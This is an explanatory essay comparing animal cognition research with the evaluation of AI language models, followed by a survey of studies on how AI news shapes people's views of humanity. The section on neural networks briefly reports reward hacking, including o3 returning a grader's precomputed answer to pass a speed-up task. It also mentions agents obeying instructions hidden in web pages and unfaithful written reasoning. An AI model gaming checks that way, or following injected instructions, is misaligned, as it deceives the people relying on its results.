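Hans was evidently getting the answers from the questioner. To find out how, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans was right 89 per cent of the time when he could see the questioner and 6 per cent when he could not, and he strained hard to see. An earlier trial with smaller blinders was poorly controlled and easy to misread. In over a third of those tests, nobody could be sure whether Hans had peeped over the edge, and he got 72 per cent of these right. Von Osten counted them as tests without sight, which made it look as if Hans did not need to see the questioner.

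The signal was a tiny movement of the head. People leaned forward slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unintentionally jerked their heads up a little, and he stopped. Pfungst had two observers with stopwatches time the person and the horse separately, to check that the jerk came before the horse's reaction. He could make Hans fail by suppressing the movement, or tap any number by producing it on purpose. Hans's remarkable ability had nothing to do with arithmetic. He reacted to movements that onlookers who did not know about them never noticed, however closely they watched.

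A language model can also pick up the answer from the people who test it, because a leading question can give away the reply the tester hopes for. If the model trained on an exam's questions and answers, a high score is poor evidence that it can reason. Testers can guard against this much as Pfungst did, by using new questions whose answers the model cannot have seen.

### Morgan's Canon

Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a British founder of comparative psychology, proposed in 1894 that nobody should credit an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. This rule, known as *Morgan's Canon*, was already ten years old at the time of the Hans case, which it fits. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it has had a profound effect on psychology as a whole, and especially on the study of animal minds.

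Psychologists disagree about how much Morgan's Canon demands. In the 2013 paper *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner distinguishes two readings. He explains that many psychologists take the Canon to mean that an animal's behaviour should be attributed to lower processes until someone proves otherwise. On the weaker reading, which he adopts, a result that both lower and higher processes could explain is not evidence for either, and the researcher should design a better experiment. Curry, in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, also thinks that people have often misread the Canon as a general ban on explaining animal behaviour by mental states.

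The weaker reading is better because a "lower" explanation is not necessarily a more likely one. Pfungst showed that Hans failed exactly when the head movements were missing, which the hypothesis that the horse could calculate could not explain. That evidence won the argument, not the point that reading head movements is simpler than adding.

Morgan's Canon is difficult to apply to language models because next-word prediction, which sceptics often name as the lower process, is the task a model is trained on and could be done by different processes. A model might predict the end of a sum by recalling the same sum from its training text or by adding the numbers. A tester can distinguish the two by using long sums that nobody has written down before, which a model that only recalls should fail.

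### Apes taught to use signs

Several researchers tested whether apes could learn a language. Apes cannot easily make the sounds of speech, so most projects used gestures or visual symbols. *Evidence of Grammatical Knowledge in Apes* describes a chimpanzee called Sarah, who used the symbol for "red" when asked the colour of an apple, though her symbol for "apple" was blue. She also responded correctly to the string "Sarah insert apple pail banana dish", putting the apple in the pail and the banana in the dish, even though "pail" and "banana" were next to each other.

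Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who grew up with a human family and learned signs from American Sign Language, is the best-known failure. The longest string that *What is human language, when did it evolve* records from him has sixteen signs, but only five different ones (give, orange, me, eat and you), and amounts to a request for an orange. Herbert Terrace, the psychologist who led the project, and his colleagues reported in *Science* in 1979 that Nim's longer strings mostly repeated signs, whereas a child's longer sentences add information. They also saw on video that his teachers had often signed just before he did and that many of his signs copied theirs, so the teachers had been prompting him without realising it, as von Osten had prompted Hans.

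*Why did humans surpass all other primates?* reports an almost unanimous consensus that the chimpanzee Nim never acquired even simple syntax. But Nim was only one animal, and his training may have been poor. *The Structural Effects of Modality on the Rise of Symbolic Language* reports that chimpanzees and bonobos raised among people who use symbols can reach a vocabulary and complexity of utterance similar to those of three-year-old children.

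Work with the bonobo Kanzi answered the charge of prompting most directly, because it tested what he understood rather than what he produced. In 1993 Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues reported that Kanzi had carried out about 72 per cent of 660 spoken requests correctly, against about 66 per cent for a two-year-old girl. In many trials the speaker was hidden behind a one-way mirror. Carrying out a request may not require grammar, however, since someone who knows only "ball" and "box" can guess what to do with "put the ball in the box". *Evidence of Grammatical Knowledge in Apes* therefore concentrates on reversible sentences, in which swapping two words gives another possible request, so the listener has to use word order.

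A newer approach studies animals' own calls instead of their use of human language. For a 2025 study in *Science*, Mélissa Berthet and her colleagues made 700 recordings of wild bonobo calls in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, each time noting more than 300 features of the situation, such as what the caller was doing and what happened next. They used these features to estimate what each call meant and whether the meaning of a combination depended on its parts. They found four kinds of combination in which it did. In three of them, one call modified the other, as "bad" does in "a bad cook", which means someone who cooks badly, not a bad person who cooks.

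Before the bonobo study, *What is human language, when did it evolve* found no evidence that animals combine meanings in this way. The bonobo result narrows that claim considerably, though it doesn't show that bonobos have a language. The bonobos combined a few calls, usually two at a time, and humans estimated the meanings from context. But nobody had taught the bonobos these combinations or rewarded them for using them, so prompting cannot explain the result as it explained much of Nim's signing.

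### A chimpanzee's memory for numbers

In 2007 a young chimpanzee named Ayumu beat a group of university students at a memory test. Inoue and Matsuzawa, in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, had taught three chimpanzee mothers and their young to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the test, five numerals appeared in scattered positions for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them. The subject then had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. A random guesser would get this right once in 120 attempts on average.

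Inoue and Matsuzawa tested nine students, the young chimpanzee Ayumu and his mother, Ai, on their memory for numerals shown for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. The shortest time is too brief for the eyes to move around the screen. The students did worse as the time got shorter. Ayumu did about equally well at every speed, with roughly 79 per cent correct at the shortest, and was significantly better than the students at the two shorter times. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults. They compared it to eidetic imagery, the ability of some children to keep a detailed picture in mind after a brief look.

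The result upset people. NHPR's *The Ultimate Animal Experience?* (2014) quotes viewers of the video, one of whom wrote, "Well it's official. I am dumber than a chimp." Other scientists objected to the comparison because each chimpanzee had completed ten sessions of 50 trials and each student only one. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice on the same task, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2021) reports that in a 2010 study by Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson, people who had followed Ayumu's training were right 90 per cent of the time, significantly more often than he was.

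Tetsuro Matsuzawa, who had led the research, was baffled by this effort and told the science writer Virginia Morell that he did not understand "this need for us to always be superior in all domains". He may have been right about some people's motives, but giving humans and chimpanzees the same practice is an ordinary control, and the experiment needed it regardless.

It is less clear what counts as equal practice, because no training schedule could give Ayumu and the students the same experience. Inoue and Matsuzawa noted that Ayumu did well from his first session of the timed test, so the ten sessions alone cannot explain his score. However, he had already spent a long time on a similar task without the time limit. The students had never done anything like it, but they had used numerals all their lives, whereas he had to learn them as arbitrary shapes.

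Read and colleagues also doubt that the test measures working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The way the squares covered the numerals may have left an after-image on the retina, which the chimpanzee could read instead of remembering the numerals. They estimate from other experiments that a chimpanzee can hold about two items at once and an adult human about seven, although this estimate relies on several assumptions about what each task requires.

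The original claim about young chimpanzees was too strong, because it rested on the best of three young performers, while Ai scored below the students' average. Ayumu's own skill is harder to dismiss, and few people would have expected it of any chimpanzee. Matsuzawa later reported that Ayumu could manage eight numerals at the shortest exposure, again with about 80 per cent correct. The two people whom Silberberg and Kearns trained had matched him on five.

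### Comparing animals with an idealised human

The unequal conditions in the Ayumu experiment favoured the chimpanzee, but such differences have more often favoured humans. In some comparisons, the children sat on a familiar adult's lap while the chimpanzees faced a stranger through a sheet of plastic, or the children saw objects from their own culture while the chimpanzees saw unfamiliar ones.

Buckner thinks researchers overlook such differences partly because they overestimate people. He uses *anthropofabulation* to mean judging non-humans against an inflated picture of human ability. This combines the mistake of defining a mental capacity by its human version with that of exaggerating how well humans exercise it. Morgan's Canon doesn't prevent these mistakes, because it is only a rule against crediting animals with too much.

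Buckner's main example is *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others see, want or believe. Chimpanzees respond to what a rival can see when they compete for food, but they have mostly failed similar tests that required cooperation. Researchers who think success in competition is enough say chimpanzees have some theory of mind. Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli require an ability to reason about mental states across very different situations, and say chimpanzees have none. Buckner points out that they are judging chimpanzees by an ability that, as Povinelli himself has conceded, people don't rely on in most of their everyday dealings with each other.

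Frequent errors don't necessarily mean that an ability is missing. A low-ranking animal that flees whenever a dominant one might be angry will often run for no reason, but an unnecessary run does it little harm, while failing to notice real anger could get it killed. An experimenter who counted only mistakes would conclude that the animal is bad at recognising anger, when it may be balancing the risks sensibly.

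Buckner's remedy comes from David Hume, who held that any explanation of a mental operation shared by humans and animals should apply to both. In practice, researchers would test ordinary humans under the same conditions before deciding what an animal's failure shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* notes that some philosophers think animal research has to meet a higher standard than research on humans. Hume's rule would stop researchers from taking the human score for granted, without lowering the standard for animals.

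### Four charges against neural networks

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, applied this reasoning to deep neural networks, the layered systems of simple processing units behind most modern AI. Critics had argued that these networks are unlike human minds because they need too much data, make bizarre errors, cannot explain themselves and exploit loopholes instead of solving problems. Buckner answered that humans do much the same. His examples are image classifiers and game-playing programs from the 2010s, and he chose not to cover language. Each criticism therefore needs to be reassessed for the systems of 2025 and 2026.

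The complaint that machines need too much data came from image recognition. Programmers trained classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures, whereas a child seems to recognise a new toy after playing with it once. Buckner replied that critics undercount the child's experience. Human vision takes in at least ten images a second, so ten minutes with a toy gives the child about 6,000 views from different angles, and the brain replays and recombines experiences during sleep. He estimated that a fair count would be in the tens of thousands.

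This reply is weaker for language models. A child of thirteen has heard or read perhaps a hundred million words, while developers now train large models on trillions. The child would have to replay every word many thousands of times in sleep to match that. Language models therefore still need far more training data than people, but a trained model can often pick up a new task from two or three examples in its instructions. Critics may say that this depends on its vast earlier training, but as Buckner observed, adults who copy a new letter after seeing it once have also been practising handwriting for years.

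The bizarre errors involved *adversarial examples*, inputs designed to fool a network. In a famous case, a change too slight for people to see made a classifier label a picture of a panda a gibbon, with 99 per cent confidence. Other networks confidently named objects in patterns that looked meaningless. Buckner cited an experiment by Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone in which people saw such patterns and had to choose from a fixed list of labels, as the network does. The participants could predict the network's choices with high accuracy. The network could not refuse to name a meaningless pattern, as a person normally can. Other researchers found that networks trained only on adversarial examples could classify ordinary pictures, so the misleading features were real patterns in the data that people do not notice.

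Adversarial errors remain a serious practical fault. In current AI agents, they usually occur when an agent follows an instruction hidden in a web page or email as if its user had written it. People can be tricked too, but a trick that works on one copy of a model will usually work on every copy. Buckner's point about inference still holds, because the fact that a system can be deceived does not show that it lacks the skill it displays the rest of the time.

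Buckner answered the charge of opacity by arguing that people are also poor at explaining what caused their own decisions. In *choice blindness* experiments, subjects choose between two options, the experimenter secretly hands them the other one, and most of them readily justify a choice they never made. In another study, researchers gave a game-playing program explanations collected from human players. People preferred these to more accurate accounts of why the program had moved, even though the explanations had no causal connection with its decisions.

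The charge still holds in part for today's systems. Researchers can trace some of the internal steps by which a language model reaches an answer, but only for a small share of what it does, and the reasoning it writes out is not always an accurate record of those steps. These gaps justify caution in using such a system, but they are a poor reason to deny that it thinks unless the critic is willing to say the same about people.

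*Reward-hacking* means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. One program learned to play a boat-racing game by circling to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. Buckner compared it with people who spent twelve hours in the video game *Fallout 4* building and dismantling copper statues to earn experience points. No one concludes that the players misunderstood the game. He also mentioned universities that chase rankings and scholars who chase citation counts.

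This charge describes AI behaviour better now than it did in 2021, because capable systems find subtler loopholes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated on a task to make a program run faster. The model found the correct answer that the grading software had already calculated and returned it. When METR asked o3 afterwards whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, it consistently answered no. Critics of the boat-racing program had inferred that it did not understand its task. That explanation fits o3 badly, so the modern cases raise a question more about what the system is trying to do than about whether it is intelligent.

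None of the four rebuttals proves that humans and machines think alike. The rebuttals show only that a fault found in both cannot prove that they think differently. Buckner accepted this and said that he was not trying to establish a deep similarity. He also set aside other objections as open empirical questions, including the objection that neural networks confuse causes with correlations.

### Competence and performance

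Many of these disputes rest on a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky made famous in 1965, between *competence*, an underlying ability, and *performance*, what someone does on a particular occasion. A student may pass an exam by cheating, or know the material and fail because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence for machines as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers use the distinction to interpret both successes and failures in humans, but use it for language models almost only to explain away successes.

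Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways of testing language models, including on grammar. A tester can ask a model which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and tell it to answer 1 or 2, or can check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Models often did better when their probabilities were measured directly. Answering a question about grammar is an extra task, which a small child who speaks correctly might also fail. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about tests of whether a model can follow someone's mistaken belief. A model that cannot answer in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right continuation.

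Unequal preparation also affects comparisons between humans and language models, as it did with Ayumu. In a test using long sentences with nested clauses, humans outperformed language models at matching verbs to their subjects. But the humans had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the humans or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the humans had faced.

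Models may also fail because they have too little computation for the problem. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that has to fill the gap in a sentence. Someone putting glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars because the blank "were too big". After a few internal steps, the model's top answer is "jars", but after more steps it is "glow sticks", which is correct. The model and the question are the same throughout, so a tester who stopped it early would have wrongly reported that it couldn't solve the problem.

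This defence would be easy to abuse, since any failure could be blamed on circumstances. Millière and Rathkopf guard against this by requiring that the extra demand actually lowers performance and is separate from the ability under test. People can still disagree about what is separate, as researchers did over whether counting is part of reasoning by analogy. Some models that did well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" did worse when the tester scrambled the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and his colleagues accepted the scores but answered that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which those models did badly without a tool.

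Human errors need the same treatment. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) observes that linguists often excuse people's grammatical slips as performance errors while expecting near-perfect accuracy from a model. It suggests that a fair comparison would either discount slips by both people and models or count them for both under matched conditions.

### Human-like output by another route

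The sceptic's best reply is to accept all these demands for fairness but question the comparison with animals. Chimpanzees and humans share a common ancestor and have similar brains. If a chimpanzee solves a problem as a person does, even making the same mistakes, a similar process is a natural explanation, because little else would make the two behave alike. A language model is trained to produce text like that written by humans, so its output would resemble ours whether or not it used a similar process.

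Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose an observer initially thinks a subject is as likely to share the human process as not, and that a subject who shares it will behave in a human-like way 80 per cent of the time. If a chimpanzee without the process would behave that way only 10 per cent of the time, seeing the behaviour raises the probability of a shared process from 50 to 89 per cent. If a language model without the process would behave that way 60 per cent of the time, the probability rises only to 57 per cent. The models that interrogators took for human in the 2025 Turing-test trials had instructions to play a human character, so their rate of human-like behaviour without the process should be higher than 60 per cent, making the evidence weaker still.

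This is a good argument, and a fair test cannot answer it, because equal conditions don't change where the model's habits came from. It also applies to animals such as Hans and Nim, who learned from people who rewarded them for human-looking answers. That is one reason their successes were weaker evidence than the calls of untaught bonobos.

But the argument is about whether the process is shared, and a machine can have an ability without exercising it the way humans do. Millière and Rathkopf use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for the assumption that a method unlike the human one cannot be a general or genuine solution. They agree that a giant table of memorised sums would not amount to competence at addition, because it would fail on any sum outside the table, but a general method of adding would, even if no human used it. One objection is that human thought is the only sensible yardstick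 for a machine trained on human data. They reply that it is a reasonable place to start looking, but that resemblance to humans should not be a condition for having a mental capacity.

The sceptic's argument is also weaker when the output goes beyond anything in the training text. A model that proves a theorem no human had proved cannot have copied the proof. But the model may have found the proof in an unfamiliar way, so the result is strong evidence of mathematical ability but weak evidence of a human-like mind.

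To find out which route a system takes, researchers have to look inside it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this for simple addition in 2025. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done this, it described the method schools teach, adding the units and carrying the one. That explanation came from human text and did not match what the model had done, as the sceptic would predict, but the model had really added the numbers, using a method of its own.

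## How news of AI ability changes people's idea of human nature

Most people never test a machine themselves but read that one has won at Go or passed an exam. Since the mid-2010s, psychologists have studied how such news affects what people think about human beings. In some experiments, it led people to put more weight on morality, love and personality. In others, it led them to see ordinary people as colder and more like machines, and to care less about how employers treat them.

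### The AI effect

When AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin of Stanford University noticed that people often discussed the news defensively, shifting the conversation to what AI still could not do (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*). Santoro and Monin suspected that people were changing their idea of what it means to be human. In 2023 they published five studies of this, with 5,111 participants in all.

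The researchers first listed 20 human attributes. They thought people share ten of these with AI, such as using logic, using language, doing computations, remembering things and recognising faces. The other ten seemed distinctive to humans, and included having beliefs, a sense of humour, a personality and relationships, being moral, and feeling love. To check the split, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. The respondents rated humans higher on all 20, by a little on the shared attributes and by a lot on the distinctive ones. They rated humans higher even on doing computations, although pocket calculators outperform people at arithmetic. A "shared" attribute is therefore one where people think machines come close to humans, whether or not machines have in fact surpassed them.

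In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable features of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. Santoro and Monin called this the *AI effect*.

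Santoro and Monin had also expected readers of the AI article to rate the attributes humans share with AI as less essential to human nature, but the ratings for logic and language stayed the same. Hofstadter thought less of chess after Deep Blue's first match, whereas these participants gave more importance to traits that the machines seemed to lack.

The later studies tested other explanations for the effect. The article might have worked by making people think of a non-human thing in human terms, which could also happen with things other than AI. Participants might have guessed what the researchers wanted and answered accordingly. Something specific to that article might also have caused the effect, so in one study participants simply learned that AI was advancing. According to Monin, the ratings of distinctive attributes rose every time.

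The pattern is also evidence against a simpler explanation, that participants were naming whatever separates humans from the thing they had read about. If that were true, readers of the tree article would have rated nearly every attribute highly, since trees have neither logic nor love, and readers of the AI article would have rated logic lower. Instead, the two groups differed in how they rated love and the other distinctive attributes. Participants gave these ratings minutes after reading, and the studies don't show how long the change lasts or whether it affects behavior.

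### Why a group that loses changes the comparison

Santoro and Monin took their explanation from *social identity theory*, which holds that people define themselves partly through the groups they belong to, and want those groups to be distinct from others and compare well with them. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) describes experiments in which even strangers divided into two groups by a coin toss rated members of their own group more highly and gave them more money.

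According to the theory, a group that loses a comparison can respond in several ways. If a school keeps losing to its neighbour at football, its pupils could move to the other school or train harder. They could also decide that football matters less than they used to think, or that a school should be judged by its choir. Psychologists call these last two responses *social creativity*, because they improve the group's standing without changing any result. People cannot join the machines and have little hope of beating them at Go again, so the theory predicts that they will use social creativity.

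Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, tested this prediction before Santoro and Monin published. Their preliminary study found that a human Go champion's defeat by an AI threatened people's sense of humans as rational and refined. In three further studies, participants who first thought about a comparison between humans and machines were more inclined than a control group to regard alternative traits, such as emotional responsiveness, as uniquely human or as areas where humans are superior to machines. In a fourth study, a perceived loss of distinctiveness in the threatened traits led people to value the alternative traits more. Santoro and Monin, using different materials, found the same shift from thinking to feeling.

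However, people do not switch to just any trait that machines lack. PsyPost's *Fears about AI push workers to embrace creativity over coding* describes nine studies by Gamez-Djokic and colleagues on what people value when automation threatens jobs. Participants consistently emphasized creativity more, but not social skills such as collaboration and communication. They did not turn to creativity when the competition came from foreign workers. The result for social skills seems at odds with Monin's own forecast that employers will increasingly look for interpersonal skills. One possible reason is that people answer differently when asked what will earn them a living than when asked what makes them human. Their choice of creativity is also odd, since machines already compete with people in some creative work.

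### Robots that look like people

Social identity theory also predicts a *threat to distinctiveness*, the discomfort people feel when an outgroup becomes too similar to their own group, even if it doesn't beat them at anything. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016), in *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, compared this discomfort to the way groups react to impostors, who can make membership less meaningful by passing as members.

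In one study, 182 Italians looked at photographs of robots. Some saw mechanical robots, such as one shaped like a snake. Others saw humanoids, which have a head and limbs but are obviously machines, and the rest saw androids, which are designed to copy the human body. They then rated their agreement with statements such as "The robot seems to lessen the value of human existence". On a seven-point scale, average agreement was 2.2 for mechanical robots, 2.6 for humanoids and 3.2 for androids. The midpoint is 4, so even the androids caused only mild concern.

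The androids' looks explained the concern. Participants also credited androids with more feelings than the other robots, but this did not explain it. In a follow-up, 51 psychology students, nearly all women, rated all three types of robot and also said how much each blurred the boundary between people and machines. Androids scored 4.5 on blurring, compared with 1.7 for mechanical robots, and the blurring partly accounted for the greater harm that students expected from androids. Ferrari and colleagues note that an earlier Japanese study found a similar difference between androids and humanoids.

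The measure of harm is loose because it combines worry about the value of human existence with fears that people might use the robot for evil or that it will soon control humans. Only the first is clearly about human identity. The participants also looked at still pictures. Chatbots have no bodies, so we can learn little from these results about how people react to them.

### Downgrading thought

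Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, borrowed the boundary-blurring questions and got a result that differs from the AI effect in both respects. They ran three experiments with 920 Chinese participants. The experiments used a common distinction between two parts of the mind: *agency*, the capacity to think, plan and act, and *experience*, the capacity to feel. Some participants read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency. Others read that robots were still at an early stage, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example.

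People who read about highly capable robots rated agency as less essential to humans, averaging 4.65 on a seven-point scale, against 5.20 for those who read about the Roomba and 5.01 for a control group that read nothing. The second and third experiments also measured ratings of experience, which did not change. In the last experiment, Xu and colleagues told everyone that robots were advancing but varied whether the text described robots' agency as similar to that of humans or as working in a fundamentally different way. People who read that it was similar rated agency as slightly less essential, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

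Santoro and Monin found that feeling came to seem more central to humanity while thinking did not change, whereas Xu and colleagues found that thinking came to seem less central while feeling did not change. Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. First, they asked about thought and morality, whereas Santoro and Monin's list of shared traits included abilities such as detecting sounds, which nobody had thought central to humanity and whose ratings therefore had little room to fall. (Santoro and Monin had listed morality as a *distinctive* trait, so the two teams also drew the line between human and machine in different places.) Second, every participant in the Chinese experiments that measured experience read about robots of some kind, so feelings may have seemed important to all of them from the start.

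The wording of the question may matter more than either. Xu and colleagues asked which abilities are "more essential for humans versus robots", on a scale with robots at one end and humans at the other. Someone who has just learned that ChatGPT plans well might rate planning closer to the robot end because it now seems essential to robots too, even if they think it is just as important for people as before. Santoro and Monin asked only how essential a trait is to being human. Their question is a better test of whether people had come to see thought as less essential to being human, and on their evidence people had not.

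### Emotional machines and dehumanization

Participants in all these experiments thought about human nature in general. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, studied how people see other people, and their findings are less comfortable. *Dehumanization* here means failing to see others as fully able to think or feel. It can be slight and unintended, as when a customer treats a cashier like a machine.

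Their explanation depends on how examples affect judgements of a category. After thinking about a politician involved in a scandal, people trust politicians in general less, because they judge the category to be more like the example. Psychologists call this *assimilation*. An extreme example can have the opposite effect, called *contrast*. For example, people rate themselves as less athletic after comparing themselves with the basketball player Michael Jordan. Kim and McGill reasoned that a machine with apparent feelings seems similar enough to people to affect how they judge humans. Because it still seems to have less of a mind than a human does, it should lower their judgement of humans.

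In the first study, 195 people watched the robot Atlas either dance or do parkour (running and jumping over obstacles). The robot seemed to have more of a mind to those who saw it dance, and they were then more willing to support giving factory workers meal-replacement shakes instead of meals, housing them in tiny capsule rooms, and tracking their movements with wristbands. Average support was low in both groups, at 3.0 out of 7 after the dancing and 2.6 after the parkour.

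A study of 451 people added a twist. Half of them read an ordinary description of the robot's abilities, and half also read that it could see in infrared, ultraviolet and X-ray. Everyone then rated people in general on statements such as that a person would be "mechanical and cold, like a robot". Higher scores mean more dehumanization:

| Robot's abilities | Watched it dance | Watched it do parkour |
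|---|---|---|
| Comparable to a human's | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| Plainly non-human | 2.83 | 3.16 |

The dancing robot lowered people's view of humans when its abilities were ordinary, but raised that view when the robot had X-ray vision. Wounded pride does not easily explain this, because the robot with superhuman vision should have hurt people's pride more. Kim and McGill also measured how threatened people felt, and controlling for this did not change the result.

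They then tested emotional ability separately from intelligence. The 651 participants read about an AI therapist that responds to subtle emotions, an AI that makes intricate medical diagnoses, or a program that summarises questionnaires. Dehumanization was higher among those who read about the therapist (3.12) than among those who read about the diagnostic AI (2.92) or the questionnaire program (2.86). The last two groups did not differ significantly, so the study detected no effect of intelligence alone.

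In another study, 280 people rated both AI and a random stranger on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a mentally and emotionally mature human). Reading an article that praised AI's emotional abilities, rather than one that stressed its emotional limits, raised AI's average rating from 27 to 41 and lowered the stranger's from 83 to 78. Participants also read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses, then chose whether they would like an Amazon or a Costco gift card if they won a draw. Of those who had read the article praising AI, 65 per cent chose Amazon, compared with 52 per cent of the others. Kim and McGill interpret this as a sign of indifference to the workers, but it could also mean that an enthusiastic article about AI makes people feel warmer towards a technology company.

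These effects are small, and each followed a single video or article. They are still more worrying than the AI effect because they concern how people might treat a particular person, not just what people say about humanity.

### Robots and prejudice between human groups

Jackson and colleagues started from the more hopeful idea that making robots noticeable might reduce prejudice by increasing *panhumanism*, their term for a feeling of closeness to all other humans. Two people of different religions, for example, may seem much alike next to a robot, since both eat and sleep. The researchers ran six studies with 3,312 participants.

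In one experiment, reading that robots were taking over more jobs made people slightly less prejudiced than reading that this trend was a myth. They were asked which of four groups they would refuse to live near (people of another race, people of another religion, immigrants and gay people). Those who read about robots taking jobs named 0.38 groups on average, compared with 0.59 for those who read that the trend was a myth. In another experiment, 599 people rated how they would feel about members of such groups as a doctor, a manager or a husband or wife for their child. Those who also had to rate "an advanced humanoid robot" for the same roles rated the human groups about eight points higher on a 100-point scale. That may not be a fall in prejudice at all, because the human groups could have seemed more acceptable only in comparison with a robot.

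Better evidence comes from a game in which 729 players divided bonuses, averaging $100 each, among members of an imaginary community. When the community was entirely human, Black workers received $4.67 less than white workers. When it included robots, the gap was $1.29 and no longer statistically significant. If robots had simply made every human look more deserving, both groups' bonuses would have risen equally, leaving the gap unchanged. The gap between white and Asian workers also shrank, but not by a statistically significant amount.

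In the fifth study, participants who wrote a short essay about the growing robot workforce later identified with about one more human group, out of twelve, than those who wrote about breakfast or about feeling anxious. People who identified with more groups were also less prejudiced, but writing about robots did not reduce prejudice overall. Jackson and colleagues suspect that their measure of panhumanism, which involved dragging groups into boxes on a screen, distracted people from their essays. The effect on prejudice may also be weak and not always appear.

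Outside the laboratory, however, automation seems to accompany more prejudice. *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes how automation increases competition for jobs and strains relations between native-born workers and immigrants. *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?*, a summary from the Institute for the Future of Work, reports that prejudice is high in the countries that are automating fastest. It gives Jackson and colleagues' explanation that gradual job losses with no obvious cause lead people to blame each other, while seeing a robot take a job gives them something in common. If so, today's AI may do little for solidarity, because people cannot see a language model that a firm uses instead of hiring.

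### What could reconcile the findings

The experiments asked different questions, which explains some of the conflict. A person can believe that love is essential to being human and still find a stranger cold. The two beliefs might be connected. If news of AI leads people to expect more warmth from a true human being, they could start to see ordinary people as falling short. An experiment that asked the same readers both questions would show whether this happens.

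The kind of machine probably explains more. When a machine wins at Go or makes a diagnosis, people can still treat feelings as distinctively human, as participants did in the studies by Cha and colleagues and by Santoro and Monin. A machine that seems to have feelings removes that option. Kim and McGill found dehumanization after the AI therapist but not after the diagnostic program, which fits this account. *Artefacts of Change*, a philosophical paper on humanoid robots, predicts both a continual search for new traits that set humans apart and a more mechanistic view of what humans are. The experiments suggest that people are more likely to search for new traits when machines seem clever, and to adopt the mechanistic view when machines seem emotional.

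How different a machine looks from a human may also matter. When Kim and McGill's dancing robot had X-ray vision, people contrasted it with humans instead of treating it as an example of what humans are like. Jackson and colleagues' robots may similarly have seemed like outsiders, which made all humans look like one group. But this explanation doesn't fit every result, because the robot that their participants imagined as a son-in-law was humanoid, and the human groups still gained from the comparison.

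The role of threat is the least settled question. Ferrari and colleagues and Xu and colleagues found that a blurred boundary between humans and machines helps explain people's reactions, while Kim and McGill found that feeling threatened did not explain their results. Much of this evidence is correlational, even though it comes from experiments, because researchers usually vary what people read and then measure the supposed cause rather than varying it too. The last of the six studies in *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* measured the threat to human uniqueness after people had said whether they would work with the AI, so the paper claims only a correlation. Kim and McGill's first study has the same weakness, because participants were asked about the robot's mind after they were asked about the workers. Xu and colleagues' last experiment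 avoids the problem by varying the threat itself, and the effect was small.

Most of these results also come from a time when few people had talked to a capable machine. Santoro and Monin, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, say they collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. They ask whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened by them. Xu and colleagues' experiments are more recent and used ChatGPT as an example, but they compared one kind of robot with another, so they cannot show whether the AI effect has faded.

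Repeating the original experiment would not settle this either. Its control group read about trees and so was not thinking about AI for a few minutes, but this is harder to achieve now that AI is in the news every day. If the two groups gave the same ratings today, the effect might have worn off, or both groups might already be affected. Asking comparable people to rate the same 20 attributes every year would help distinguish these possibilities, especially for attributes that chatbots now appear to display, such as a sense of humour and a personality. If people respond to these attributes as Santoro and Monin's participants responded to logic, they will keep calling them essential to being human and put more weight on whatever machines still seem to lack.

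## Why people rate the same work lower when it is credited to AI

Art draws on traits that people call distinctively human, such as feeling and personality, yet AI systems now produce pictures and poems that most people cannot reliably tell from human work. Psychologists have used this to test how much people's judgment of a work depends on who they think made it. In a typical experiment, two groups rate the same picture, but one group reads that a person painted it and the other reads that an AI did. The difference between the two groups' ratings is the *label effect*.

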